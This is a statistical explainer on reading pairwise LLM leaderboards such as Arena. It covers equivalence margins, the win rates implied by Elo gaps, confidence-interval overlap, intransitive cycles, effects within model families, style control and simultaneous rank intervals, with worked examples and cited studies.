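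Together with the ordinary test, the procedure has four possible outcomes:

| Result | 90% interval | Significantly different from 50%? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against E, 138 wins in 200 | 64% to 74% | Yes | No |
| 500 wins in 1,000 | 47% to 53% | No | Yes |
| 5,200 wins in 10,000 | 51% to 53% | Yes | Yes |
| A against B, 108 wins in 200 | 48% to 60% | No | No |

A pair can be significantly different and still equivalent, because a real difference can be too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, reports four models whose scores differed significantly between the two languages. The gaps were at most 4.8 points, and all four models passed an equivalence test with a 10-point margin.

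If A's true win rate against B is 54%, it is inside the 5-point margin by only 1 point, so establishing equivalence with 80% power would take about 15,400 battles. Equivalence within a margin is also not transitive. If A and B are within 2 points of each other on a benchmark, and so are B and C, A and C could be up to 4 points apart.

The fourth outcome, neither significantly different nor equivalent, is common. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between language models and compressed versions of them. With an equivalence margin of 2 points, about 71% had this outcome. Singh estimates that a typical comparison needs 1,855 questions for 80% power, but that figure is too low because its formula allows for only one of the two equivalence tests failing. With that many questions, two equal models would pass both tests only 60% of the time. The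 formula in Lakens's paper gives about 2,570 questions.

Equal scores also don't mean models are interchangeable. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those, the two got different questions right.

### Who should set the margin?

The margin should reflect what matters to the people affected by the choice. In medicine, researchers can ask patients. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of people with lower back pain, who mark its intensity on a 100-millimetre line. They say they feel slightly better once the mark has changed by 9 millimetres, so a smaller difference between two treatments may not matter to them.

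A company choosing between A and a cheaper B could set the margin by deciding what win rate would justify A's higher price. If it would pay extra only for a model that wins at least 55% of battles, 5 points is a sensible margin. B's developer is a poor choice to set the margin, because a wider one would let them claim that B is as good as A with less data.

Some studies justify their margins in other ways. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because this is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores, and also reports results for 5 and 7 points. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tests all 28 pairs within a group of eight models with a margin of 5 points, because the gap between that group and another is 30 to 48 points. A 5-point difference is small compared with that gap, but it might still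 matter to someone choosing among the eight.

If there is no practical basis for choosing a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest difference that the study has the resources to examine reliably. For 200 battles, that would be about 10 points, so researchers could call two models equivalent even if one wins 59% of the time. This margin depends on the study's resources and has little to do with what users would notice.

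Researchers should set the margin before seeing the results. A team that had already seen A's 54% could choose a margin of 10 points, and A and B would pass as equivalent. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) did set one in advance, at 5 points, and tested its systems on 635 rules. One system was equivalent to GPT-5.2 within that margin. The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 passed only at 7 points, so the study reported near-parity instead of a match.

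No single equivalence margin suits every reader of a leaderboard. The leaderboard can instead publish the smallest margin at which each pair would pass an equivalence test, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for its own results. For a win rate, this margin is the distance from 50% plus 1.645 standard errors. It is 9.8 points for A and B and 8.8 points for B and C, and readers can compare these margins with the difference that matters to them.

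The margin also needs a rule for counting ties. On the 1,000 shared questions, A's win rate is 60% if ties are excluded, which is outside a 5-point margin. If ties count as half wins, the rate is 51%, with a 90% interval from 50.2% to 51.8%, so the two models are equivalent within that margin.

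## How much does a small rating gap mean?

The Elo formula converts a rating gap into an expected win rate. Near 50%, each rating point adds about 0.14 percentage points, so a seven-point gap corresponds to a win rate of about 51%.

| Rating gap | Win rate of the higher-rated model | Decisive battles needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | 37,900 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,480 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 2,370 |
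| 50 | 57.1% | 380 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 100 |

The last column applies the earlier formula for 80% power to direct battles between the two models. In the invented matrix, A's 54% win rate against B corresponds to a rating gap of 28 points, and its 69% win rate against E corresponds to a gap of 139 points.

Arena counts a tie as half a win, so the win rates implied by its ratings include ties. About a quarter of its votes are currently ties. With a gap of 20 points, the higher-rated model would win about 40 of 100 battles, lose 35 and tie 25. Leaving out ties widens the gaps. In mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash by 25 points on the main leaderboard and by 33 on the version without ties.

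### Real gaps and gaps that matter

A significance test checks whether a gap is real. Neither the test nor more votes can show whether the gap matters to a user.

A rating's standard error is about 347/√n points, so the standard error of the gap between two models with n votes each is about 491/√n. A five-point gap becomes significant at about 37,000 votes per model, and a two-point gap at about 231,000. In Arena's mid-November ratings, an Anthropic model with 153,897 votes has 1,414 points and a Google model with 124,897 votes has 1,409, each with an interval of ±2. If their errors are independent, the p-value for the gap is about 0.0005. The gap implies a 50.7% win rate for the Anthropic model.

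Hardly any user would notice a gap that small. Even with a gap of 20 points, the lower-rated model would come out ahead in about a quarter of 100-prompt comparisons, assuming no ties.

Other differences between models, such as cost, are often easier to notice than a small rating gap. On 22 November, Arena's leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, was rated 29 points above Gemini 3.8 Flash, so Flash should win about 46% of their battles. Arena put the median cost of a task at $0.05 for Carbon and $0.01 for Flash.

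Small gaps can still matter to a company that serves many people. With a million daily requests, a 50.7% win rate means that users would prefer the better model's answer about 14,000 more times a day than the other model's. A developer might reasonably work hard for that gain, while an individual choosing a chatbot could ignore it.

### Overlapping intervals

Many readers treat two models as tied if their confidence intervals overlap. This rule misses real differences.

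Suppose two ratings each have a 95% interval of ±h and their errors are independent. The intervals overlap until the gap between the ratings reaches 2h. The 95% interval for the gap itself is only ±1.41h, because one rating is unlikely to be far too high while the other is far too low. A gap between 1.41h and 2h is therefore significant at the 5% level even though the two ratings' intervals overlap. At a gap of 2h, z is 2.77 and the p-value is about 0.006.

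For intervals of different widths, the gap is significant if it is larger than

√(h₁² + h₂²)

The overlap rule uses h₁ + h₂ instead. The two rules differ most when the intervals are equally wide and barely differ when one is much narrower than the other.

Checking whether one model's rating lies outside the other's interval is too lenient. When the two intervals are equally wide, a gap that just passes this check has a p-value of 0.17.

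Because the overlap rule is strict, it works a little like a correction for multiple comparisons. Its cutoff of 0.0056 is the same as a Bonferroni correction for nine tests. That may suit someone comparing a few models, but it is far too lenient for comparing all the pairs on Arena.

### OpenAI's o3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick

When LMArena released its ranking code, it published ratings fitted to a public dataset of about 140,000 votes from 2025. OpenAI's o3 had a rating of 1,079.39 (interval 1,072.86 to 1,085.92). The experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, customized for human preference, had a rating of 1,067.21 (interval 1,059.38 to 1,075.04).

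The intervals overlap by about two points. The printed variances are 11.09 and 15.95, so if the errors are independent,

z = (1,079.39 − 1,067.21) / √(11.09 + 15.95) = 2.34

and the p-value is 0.019. That is reasonable evidence that voters preferred o3, provided that someone chose the pair in advance. LMArena's table has ten models and so 45 pairs, and the result would not survive a Bonferroni correction for all of them.

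The gap of 12 points implies a win rate of about 52% for o3, assuming the usual scale, on which 400 points mean odds of 10 to 1. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives Arena's conversion as 400 times the Bradley–Terry score, next to a win-rate formula based on e. Taken literally, this would make 400 points mean odds of only 2.7 to 1. A model with 20,779 votes would then have an interval of roughly ±10 points. Arena's leaderboard lists ±5 for that model, which fits the usual scale.

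Voters saw a much larger difference between o3 and the version of Maverick that Meta released for download. In Arena's October 2026 ratings without style control (an adjustment for length and formatting), o3 leads that version by 123 points, which implies a win rate of 67%.

### Covariance between ratings

The calculation for o3 and Maverick treated the errors in their ratings as independent, but errors in ratings from the same Bradley–Terry fit are never fully independent. The variance of the gap therefore needs a covariance term, as does the variance of a score difference on shared questions.

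Here the covariance between the two ratings can have either sign. If both models faced the same opponents and the fit overrates those opponents, both ratings will be too high. This makes the covariance positive and the gap more certain. Direct battles between the two models push the covariance down and make the gap less certain, because a lucky win raises one rating and lowers the other.

If the errors in o3's and Maverick's ratings had a correlation of 0.2, the p-value would fall from 0.019 to 0.009. With a correlation of −0.2, it would rise to 0.032. It would exceed 0.05 only if the correlation were below about −0.43.

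The covariance also depends on how the analyst sets the level of the scale. In the invented matrix, the gap between any two models has a standard error of about 16 points. If the analyst fixes E's rating at zero, every other rating becomes a gap from E, so A's and B's ratings each have a standard error of about 16. Treating those ratings as independent gives a standard error of 22 for the gap between A and B, which is too large because both ratings contain the same error from E's battles. Fixing a different model at zero would change every interval in the list, but the true standard error of each gap would still be about 16.

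Anyone with the votes can avoid the problem by bootstrapping the gap itself instead of each rating. Someone who has only the published intervals has to assume the two rating estimates are independent, and should not give much weight to a p-value of 0.03 or 0.07.

### The top of Arena in November 2026

The mid-November leaderboard had these six models at the top. The p-values compare each one with the leader and assume independent errors.

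| Model | Rating | Votes | Gap to leader | Leader's implied win rate | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 4 | 50.6% | 0.48 |
| Muse Wonder | 1,511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 15 | 52.2% | 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 19 | 52.7% | 0.001 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 22 | 53.2% | < 0.001 |
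| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1,503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 23 | 53.3% | < 0.001 |

The data don't establish which of the two Gemini models is better. Carbon is probably better than Meta's Muse Wonder, although their intervals overlap by a point. Carbon has the fewest votes of the six and the widest interval, so its rating is the most likely to be partly due to luck.

By 22 November, Carbon had 1,527 points and Argon had 1,520, a gap of 7 points. Argon's rating had risen from 1,517 in late October to 1,522 and then fallen to 1,520, so it had moved by about as much as the gap.

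The implied win rates stay close to 50% far down the list. The model in 50th place in mid-November had 1,471 points, 55 fewer than Carbon, and should win about 42% of its battles against Carbon.

### How a few points become first place

Arena used to rank a model below only those whose whole interval lay above its own, so models that the data could not separate could share a rank. In October 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* showed four models sharing first place, with ratings from 1,441 to 1,451. GPT-4.5 was one of them, with 1,441, while ChatGPT-4o ranked second with 1,440. GPT-4.5 probably shared first place partly because it had fewer votes than ChatGPT-4o (14,644 against 40,052) and therefore a wider interval.

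Arena has since given every model its own rank by rating, so a single model is always listed first, however small its lead. It shows ties only in a separate column for the rank spread, the range of ranks that the intervals allow.

Ranks are sometimes republished without the ratings they are based on. MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026), a bank's chart based on Arena data from 8 April, numbers the models from 1 to 40 and gives no ratings or intervals.

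In 2025, the newsletter item *Google previews upgraded Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting coding gains* reported that the new version had gained 24 points on LMArena, reaching 1,470, and 35 points on the site's web development leaderboard, and that it still ranked first on both. Those gains imply that the new version would win 53.4% and 55.0% of its battles against the old one. Both gains may well be real, but a user who switched versions would have had trouble noticing the 24-point gain.

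Later that year, when Gemini 3 Pro took the lead on three leaderboards, another article was headlined *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)*. A year later the model ranked 24th for text, about 40 points behind the leader, but its rating still implied a 44% chance of beating the leader in a battle.

Arena's pages now show the leader's margin in points, which is an improvement, but they do so even when the margin is meaningless. On 22 November, for example, Arena listed Gemini 4 Carbon as "Frontier" with a one-point lead on prompts about software and IT services. Detecting a true gap of that size would take about 950,000 decisive battles between the top two models.

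### Removing a few votes

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change the model in first place. Trying every set of votes would take far too long, so their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, and refits the ratings to check that the order has changed. The method may miss a smaller set that would also change the order.

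In a public Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing just two votes moved the second-placed model into first. The top two models were both versions of GPT-4, and the two removed votes were losses by the second-placed version to much weaker models, Vicuna-13B in 43rd place and StripedHyena-Nous-7B in 45th.

The two versions of GPT-4 must have been almost level, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. If a model has 5,000 battles against opponents of similar strength, removing one loss to a far weaker model raises its rating by only about an eighth of a point. The two versions were probably less than a point apart, and their order should not have mattered. When Huang and colleagues used ranks based on confidence intervals instead, it took 29 votes to change which models were in first place.

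These are also the worst possible votes to lose. Removing 1% of the votes (about 575) at random left the same model first in 77 of 100 trials. On the eight other datasets in the study, the leader never changed.

The share of votes that must be removed to change a ranking is a poor way to compare the robustness of datasets of different sizes. Suppose a model wins 5,100 of 10,000 decisive battles against another, which gives a z of 2.0. Removing 201 of its wins, or 2% of the battles, reverses the order. With a million battles, 501,000 wins give the same z, so the statistical evidence is equally strong, but removing 0.2% of the battles is enough to reverse the order. Huang and colleagues found that MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions, was much more robust than the arenas. Changing its leader required removing 2.7% of the human votes. They suggest that its expert judges and better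 questions explain the difference. But the three smallest of their nine datasets were the only ones that needed more than 1%, so size probably explains part of the difference.

The check is most useful for finding the few votes a lead depends on, so that someone can read them and see whether they are strange. It also shows how easily someone could manipulate a close ranking. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which adding a few hundred fake votes to 1.7 million significantly changed the top of the ranking.

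### Style control

Voters tend to like long, well-formatted answers, and a model can gain points that way without better content. Arena's default leaderboard therefore uses style control, which adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(first wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(d + s)/400))

Here d is the rating gap and s is how many points the difference in style between the two answers is worth to voters. The fit estimates both from the votes. When Arena introduced the method, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

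The adjustment is often larger than the gaps that people argue about. For 22 October 2026, both versions of the leaderboard founded by LMSYS are available, with the same number of votes for each of these models:

| Model | With style control | Without style control |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,517 (1st) | 1,526 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,509 (2nd) | 1,516 (2nd) |
| Muse Wonder | 1,509 (3rd) | 1,501 (7th) |
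| Claude Fable 5 | 1,503 (4th) | 1,491 (12th) |
| Claude Opus 5 (Max) | 1,491 (13th) | 1,508 (4th) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,485 (21st) | 1,457 (43rd) |

Claude Fable 5 is 12 points ahead of Claude Opus 5 with style control and 17 points behind without it. Both gaps are statistically significant, with p-values of about 0.0001 or less. More votes would not resolve the disagreement, because the two ratings measure different things. The raw rating measures which answers voters preferred as written, while the style-controlled rating estimates which they would prefer if both answers had the same length and formatting.

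An implied win rate from the default leaderboard therefore predicts how often a model would win if both answers had the same style, and it can differ by several points from the share of battles the model actually wins. The adjusted figure is more useful to someone who will tell the model how to format its answers, while the raw figure is more accurate for someone who will use the answers as they come. The adjustment may also remove some real differences in quality, because longer answers sometimes contain more information.

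## When do the cells disagree with a single rating?

The observed cells can break the pattern that Bradley–Terry ratings predict. The ratings put all the models in one order, so if X is rated above Y and Y above Z, the predicted cells have X beating both and winning more often against Z than against Y.

Suppose models X, Y and Z have 200 battles per pair. X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each with 120 wins, or 60%. Maximum likelihood ratings make each model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Each model won 120 battles against one opponent and 80 against the other, exactly half of its 400, so the three ratings are equal and predict 50% in every cell. Each prediction is 10 points off, and more battles at the same win rates would narrow the intervals around the ratings without reducing this error.

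A rating can also contradict a cell when there is no cycle. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows this with an example like the following. X wins 55% of its battles against Y and 55% against Z, while Y wins 73% against Z. X beats both opponents, but Y gets the higher rating. When all pairs have the same number of battles, the ratings rank models by total wins, and with 100 battles per pair Y has 118 wins to X's 110. The formula predicts that Y beats X about 53% of the time.

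### Residuals

LMSYS compared its observed and predicted heatmaps by eye in 2023. A standardised residual does this for each cell with a number. If p̂ is the win rate that the ratings predict for a pair with n decisive battles, then

residual = (observed wins − n × p̂) / √(n × p̂ × (1 − p̂))

For X against Y, this is 20/√50, or 2.8. That understates the discrepancy, because the ratings are fitted to data that include this cell, which shrinks its residual. If K models of similar strength have equal counts, dividing by √(1 − 2/K) corrects for this. With K = 3, the correction raises 2.8 to 4.9.

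The sum of the squared uncorrected residuals tests the whole matrix. If the ratings fit, this sum averages (K − 1)(K − 2)/2, the number of pairs minus the number of free ratings. For X, Y and Z, that average would be 1, but the sum is 24, which gives a p-value of about one in a million.

The ratings of the five invented models predict every cell to within 1.2 percentage points. The largest error is for A against D, where the predicted win rate is 62.2% and the observed rate is 61.0%, a standardized residual of −0.3. The squared standardized residuals sum to 0.2. Chance alone would give about 6, so real votes would almost never fit this well.

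A matrix of residuals needs a correction for multiple comparisons too. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. The ratings predicted that yi-large-preview would win 55% of its battles against yi-large, a model from the same company, but it won 65% of 229. That residual is about 3.0, with a p-value of 0.002. But the study covered 2,650 pairs, so chance alone would produce about six residuals of that size, and this cell is weak evidence by itself.

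### Cycles that come from chance

Three exactly equal models still produce winners in a finite sample. Ignoring exact ties, their three pairwise comparisons have eight equally likely outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a quarter of such triples are cyclic. Ten equal models form 120 triples, so their matrix would contain about 30 cycles from sampling noise alone.

Cycles also appear when the models differ a little. If the win rates in the invented matrix were the true rates for A, B and C, a fresh set of 200 battles per pair would still give a cycle about 3% of the time.

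To establish a cycle, all three of its cells have to be significant, after a correction if someone found it by searching many triples.

In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) counted 19 cyclic triples among 11 models in a small controlled evaluation and 393 among 57 models on Chatbot Arena. Random choices would have produced about 41 and 7,315 if every pair of models had been compared. Kendall's test gave p-values of 0.001 or less, and they concluded that the inconsistencies were insignificant. But the test's null hypothesis is that judges choose at random, so rejecting it shows that the votes contain information but doesn't show whether the remaining cycles are real. The smaller dataset has about 52 battles per pair, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so chance could account for many of its 19 cycles.

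*CHSM8* (2026) rates chess-playing models by their results against Stockfish, a chess engine set to make deliberate mistakes so that it played at a rating of 2,000. One version of CHSM8 was rated 1,890 and a rival, Otter, was rated 2,021, so CHSM8 would be expected to score 32% against Otter. It scored 56.1%, and it also beat another higher-rated rival with 57.5%. Each match had about 1,000 games, which gives a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, so the disagreement with the ratings is too large to be noise.

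The results form a cycle, since Otter's rating corresponds to a score of 53% against Stockfish, and Stockfish scored 65% against CHSM8. Otter's narrow win has a p-value of about 0.06 if no games were drawn, so the cycle is less certain than the failure of the ratings. One likely reason the ratings failed is that a rating from a single opponent partly measures how well a model exploits that opponent's mistakes.

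### How well ratings fit Arena votes

Xing tested for cycles across a whole matrix instead of one triple at a time. The test used the public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, limited to 74 pairs drawn from 32 models, with at least 100 decisive votes per pair. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of ratings could reproduce it. Xing then simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the fitted ratings to see how much cyclic variation noise alone would produce. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations, and the p-value for the real data was 0.008.

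One rating per model therefore fits these votes closely but not exactly. The largest z for any triple was about 3.0, which is unremarkable among so many triples. Counting ties as half wins also weakened the evidence against a single rating, raising the p-value to 0.06.

Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, tried to improve the fit by adding parameters, using 1.37 million comparisons between 129 models, covering 3,455 pairs. They first added parameters for ties. Older formulas use one parameter for the tendency to tie, whereas theirs gives each model several and combines those of the two models being compared. With ten per model, the typical error in a cell's number of ties fell from 104 to 23 on the data used for fitting, and from 67 to 32 on held-out data. With twenty, the held-out error rose back to 66.

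Their second addition lets some pairs be more predictable than others:

P(first wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √s

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the two models' average strengths, and s is the variance of the difference between their performances. If two models tend to do well and badly together, s is small, and the same gap in strength gives a win rate further from 50%. The formula can't produce a cycle, because dividing by √s never changes which model is expected to win more often.

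This covariance structure added 516 parameters to the plain Bradley–Terry formula. The typical error in a cell's number of wins fell from 35.1 to 17.3 on the data used for fitting but rose from 30.0 to 30.4 on held-out data, so the extra parameters had mostly fitted noise.

To predict cycles, a formula needs a cyclic part, such as the one in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026). Bakshi and colleagues tried a different formula that allows cycles, but it predicted held-out Arena votes hardly any better than plain ratings did.

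### Models from the same family

Bakshi and colleagues had more success with a narrower idea. Before looking at any votes, they labelled each pair as different versions of one model, different sizes from one generation, other models from the same lab, or unrelated. They then multiplied the log-odds in each group by one number, which takes three parameters instead of hundreds.

On 1.8 million Arena votes, the multiplier was 1.37 for two versions of the same model (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for two sizes of the same model, and 1.12 for other pairs of models from the same lab. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. In a smaller set of votes from 2025, the multipliers were also above 1, ranging from 1.15 to 1.24.

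They checked this without fitting ratings to all the votes. For each pair, they calculated the difference between the two models' log-odds against each shared opponent, then compared the average difference with the direct result. The two measures agreed for unrelated pairs. However, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive battles against Llama 3 8B, while the results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. The direct win rate has a standard error of only 0.5 points, so the gap would remain significant after correcting for all 2,650 pairs.

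The economist Gérard Debreu described the probable cause in 1960. Someone choosing between two recordings of the same piece of music compares the few details that differ, so the better recording wins consistently. Choosing between one of them and a different piece is more a matter of taste, so the results are closer to even.

The effect was estimated from only 17 pairs of versions and 49 pairs of sizes, and the multiplier for versions falls to 1.19 if ties count as half wins. It moved no model on the leaderboard by more than 8 Elo points, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. But it distorts the comparison between a new version and the old one, which is the comparison a developer cares about most.

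### Cycles from mixed prompts

A matrix can be cyclic even if no voter and no type of prompt is. Suppose a third of prompts are about programming, a third about writing and a third about mathematics, and that in each field the better model of any pair wins 80% of battles:

| Field | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | X | Y | Z |
| Writing | Y | Z | X |
| Mathematics | Z | X | Y |

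X beats Y 80% of the time in programming and mathematics but only 20% of the time in writing, so it wins (80% + 80% + 20%)/3, or 60%, overall. Y beats Z and Z beats X by the same margin, which gives the cycle at the start of this section even though the order within each field is clear. Groups of voters with different tastes can produce the same result.

Using a separate matrix for each field would remove this cycle but leave fewer battles in each cell. *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (2026) instead gives each model a strength for every field and estimates all the strengths together.

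Mixed prompts don't seem to explain the family effect, though. When Bakshi and colleagues sorted prompts into 20 topics and rated each model separately in each, the multipliers rose slightly. But prompts can still differ within a broad topic.

### Cycles within a single prompt

A language model judging the battles can prefer X's answer to Y's, Y's to Z's and Z's to X's on the same prompt. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often this happens on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that normally compares every model with one fixed baseline. The judge saw each pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged its preferences.

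As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo gave cyclic preferences on 4.0% of prompts when the three models being compared clearly differed in strength, and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23% of prompts, almost as often as if it had picked each winner by coin flip. The order of the answers affected at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three comparisons on more than 96% of prompts.

Most of this disappeared when the results were averaged over prompts. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the matrix for 20 models had no cycles in any of its 1,140 triples, but there were still smaller departures from a single rating. For example, GPT-4-Turbo won 50% against GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. A single rating would therefore predict that GPT-4-Turbo also won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

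The choice of baseline therefore matters. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings, although noise alone would make closely matched models swap places. Comparing every pair and fitting Bradley–Terry ratings raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%.

Changing the judge's instructions helped little. A checklist made cycles slightly rarer, while asking for step-by-step reasoning or allowing ties made them more common. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out that a judge that scores each answer separately can't produce a cycle on a prompt, because numbers always have an order. The paper also found fewer cycles with GPT-4o than with the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, so current judges probably produce fewer than those two older GPT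 models.

### Different algorithms, different ratings

The same cells can also give different rankings, depending on the algorithm. Daynauth and colleagues compared Bradley–Terry with Elo, Glicko and a Markov chain method. Glicko updates the ratings after every battle, as Elo does, but also tracks how uncertain each rating is. The Markov chain method ranks models by how much time imaginary walkers spend at each one as they keep moving between models, usually towards the winner of a battle.

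They measured how often a ranking kept the order of three models when the first beat the second and the second beat the third. They also fitted each algorithm to 75% of the battles and scored how well it predicted the number of wins in the rest, from 0 to 1.

| Algorithm | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, controlled data | Prediction, Arena | Prediction, controlled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77% | 57% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
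| Elo | 68% | 53% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 57% | 53% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51% | 52% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The algorithms made nearly equal predictions on the controlled data, where every model had about 500 battles. On Arena, some models had 30 times as many battles as others, and the rank correlations between algorithms ranged from 0.74 to 0.94.

Daynauth and colleagues recommend Glicko for large, uneven datasets and Bradley–Terry for all others. They advise against Elo despite its good predictions, because its ranking depends on a tuning parameter and on the order of the battles. Two runs that each averaged over 10,000 random orders still ranked one pair of models in opposite order.

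The table overstates the case for Glicko. A Bradley–Terry fit reproduces every model's total number of decisive wins in the data used to fit it, so it is surprising that it predicts poorly for some models on a random quarter of the same data. The cause may be details of the implementation or the handling of ties.

### A direct cell or a rating?

The cell for A against B uses only the 200 battles between them, while their ratings use all 2,000 battles in the matrix. If K models are of similar strength and every pair has the same number of battles, the win rate implied by two models' ratings is as precise as a direct estimate from K/2 times as many battles. That is 2.5 times as many for five models and 10 times as many for 20. For A and B, the direct estimate is 54.0% with a standard error of 3.5 points, and the ratings imply 53.9% with a standard error of 2.2 points.

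This extra precision helps only if the pair's win rate is close to what the ratings predict. As Wang notes, pooling a model's results over all its opponents hides anything specific to one pair. More votes don't reduce the resulting error. For A and B, the direct cell is the better estimate if the ratings' prediction is off by more than about 2.7 points.

Bakshi and colleagues simulated a developer who wants to know how often a new version beats the old one. The developer can spend a budget of decisive battles on unrelated opponents and read the win rate from the ratings, or spend it on direct battles. The table gives the typical error in percentage points:

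| Decisive battles | Through ratings | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

The simulation assumes the family effect, so it adds no evidence that the effect exists. But if the effect is real, direct battles are the better choice at every budget.

Readers of an existing leaderboard can't choose how the votes were distributed across pairs of models. If two models have had only 20 battles, their direct cell has a standard error of 11 percentage points, and the ratings are the better guide even if the models are closely related. For closely related models, the direct cell becomes as accurate as the ratings at about 400 battles, when its standard error falls to 2.5 points, roughly the lasting error of the ratings in the simulation. The ratings fit unrelated models better, so the direct cell needs more battles to match them.

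It is also possible to combine the two estimates, using the same kind of shrinkage that Gelman and colleagues recommend for scores. If the ratings are typically wrong by m points for pairs of this kind, the direct cell gets a weight of

m² / (m² + SE²)

and the ratings get the rest. For yi-large-preview against yi-large, the direct win rate of 65% has a standard error of 3.2 points. With m at 2.5, it gets a weight of 38%, and the combined estimate is about 59%. For the two Llama models, with 7,797 battles, the direct cell gets about 95% of the weight.

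## How can pairwise tests be turned into a ranking?

After Holm's correction, four of the ten pairs in the invented example have a significant winner: A beats D, and A, B and C each beat E. These four results don't put the five models in order, but they limit the rank that each model could hold. With K models, the limits come from counting:

best rank = 1 + number of models that significantly beat it

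worst rank = K − number of models that it significantly beats

No model significantly beats A, so A could be first. It beats D and E, so at least two models are below it and it can't be lower than third.

| Model | Significantly beaten by | Significantly beats | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | D, E | 1 to 3 |
| B | – | E | 1 to 4 |
| C | – | E | 1 to 4 |
| D | A | – | 2 to 5 |
| E | A, B, C | – | 4 to 5 |

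Each unresolved pair that includes a model adds one rank to that model's rank interval. Model A has two unresolved pairs, with B and C, so its interval contains three ranks.

Rank intervals can also show whether a model is among the top few. A is in the top three because its worst rank is third, and E isn't because its best rank is fourth. The data don't determine whether B, C or D belongs there. A could be called the best of the five only if its worst rank were first.

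### Why all the intervals hold at once

If the winner of every significant comparison is truly the better model, D's true rank can't be above its best rank, because every model that significantly beats D is truly better. It also can't be below its worst rank, because every model that D significantly beats is truly worse. The same reasoning applies to every other model, so a rank interval can be wrong only if at least one significant result is wrong.

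If the correction covers all pairs, the probability of any wrong result is at most 5%. The probability that all five rank intervals are correct is therefore at least 95%, and the ranks need no further correction. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* uses this argument to prove that its rank intervals are valid.

The proof requires the right winner in each pair, which is a stronger condition than avoiding false positives between equal models. Bonferroni's simultaneous confidence intervals meet it, because an interval that contains the true win rate can't lie entirely on the wrong side of 50%. Bonferroni resolves the same four pairs as Holm here, so the guarantee applies to the table.

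The proof also assumes that a true order exists. In the cycle of X, Y and Z, each model won 120 of its 200 battles against the next. Each result has a p-value of 0.005 and stays significant after a Bonferroni correction. If all three are correct, the models have no true order. The counting rule gives every model a rank of 2, because each beats one rival and loses to the other.

### A guarantee for one model at a time

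Someone who cares about only one model doesn't need a correction for all ten pairs. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, use a procedure that Holm described in 2013. For each model, it works as follows:

1. Test whether the model is better than each of its K − 1 rivals, using one-sided tests and Holm's correction at the 2.5% level. Subtract the number of significant results from K to get the worst rank.
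2. Test whether each rival is better than the model, again at the 2.5% level. Add one to the number of significant results to get the best rank.

Each model's interval then has at least a 95% chance of containing its true rank. In the invented example, this resolves one more pair. B's win over D has a one-sided p-value of 0.0081, just below the cutoff of 0.0083, so B's interval narrows to ranks 1–3 and D's to ranks 3–5. With the continuity correction, the p-value would be 0.0098 and neither interval would narrow.

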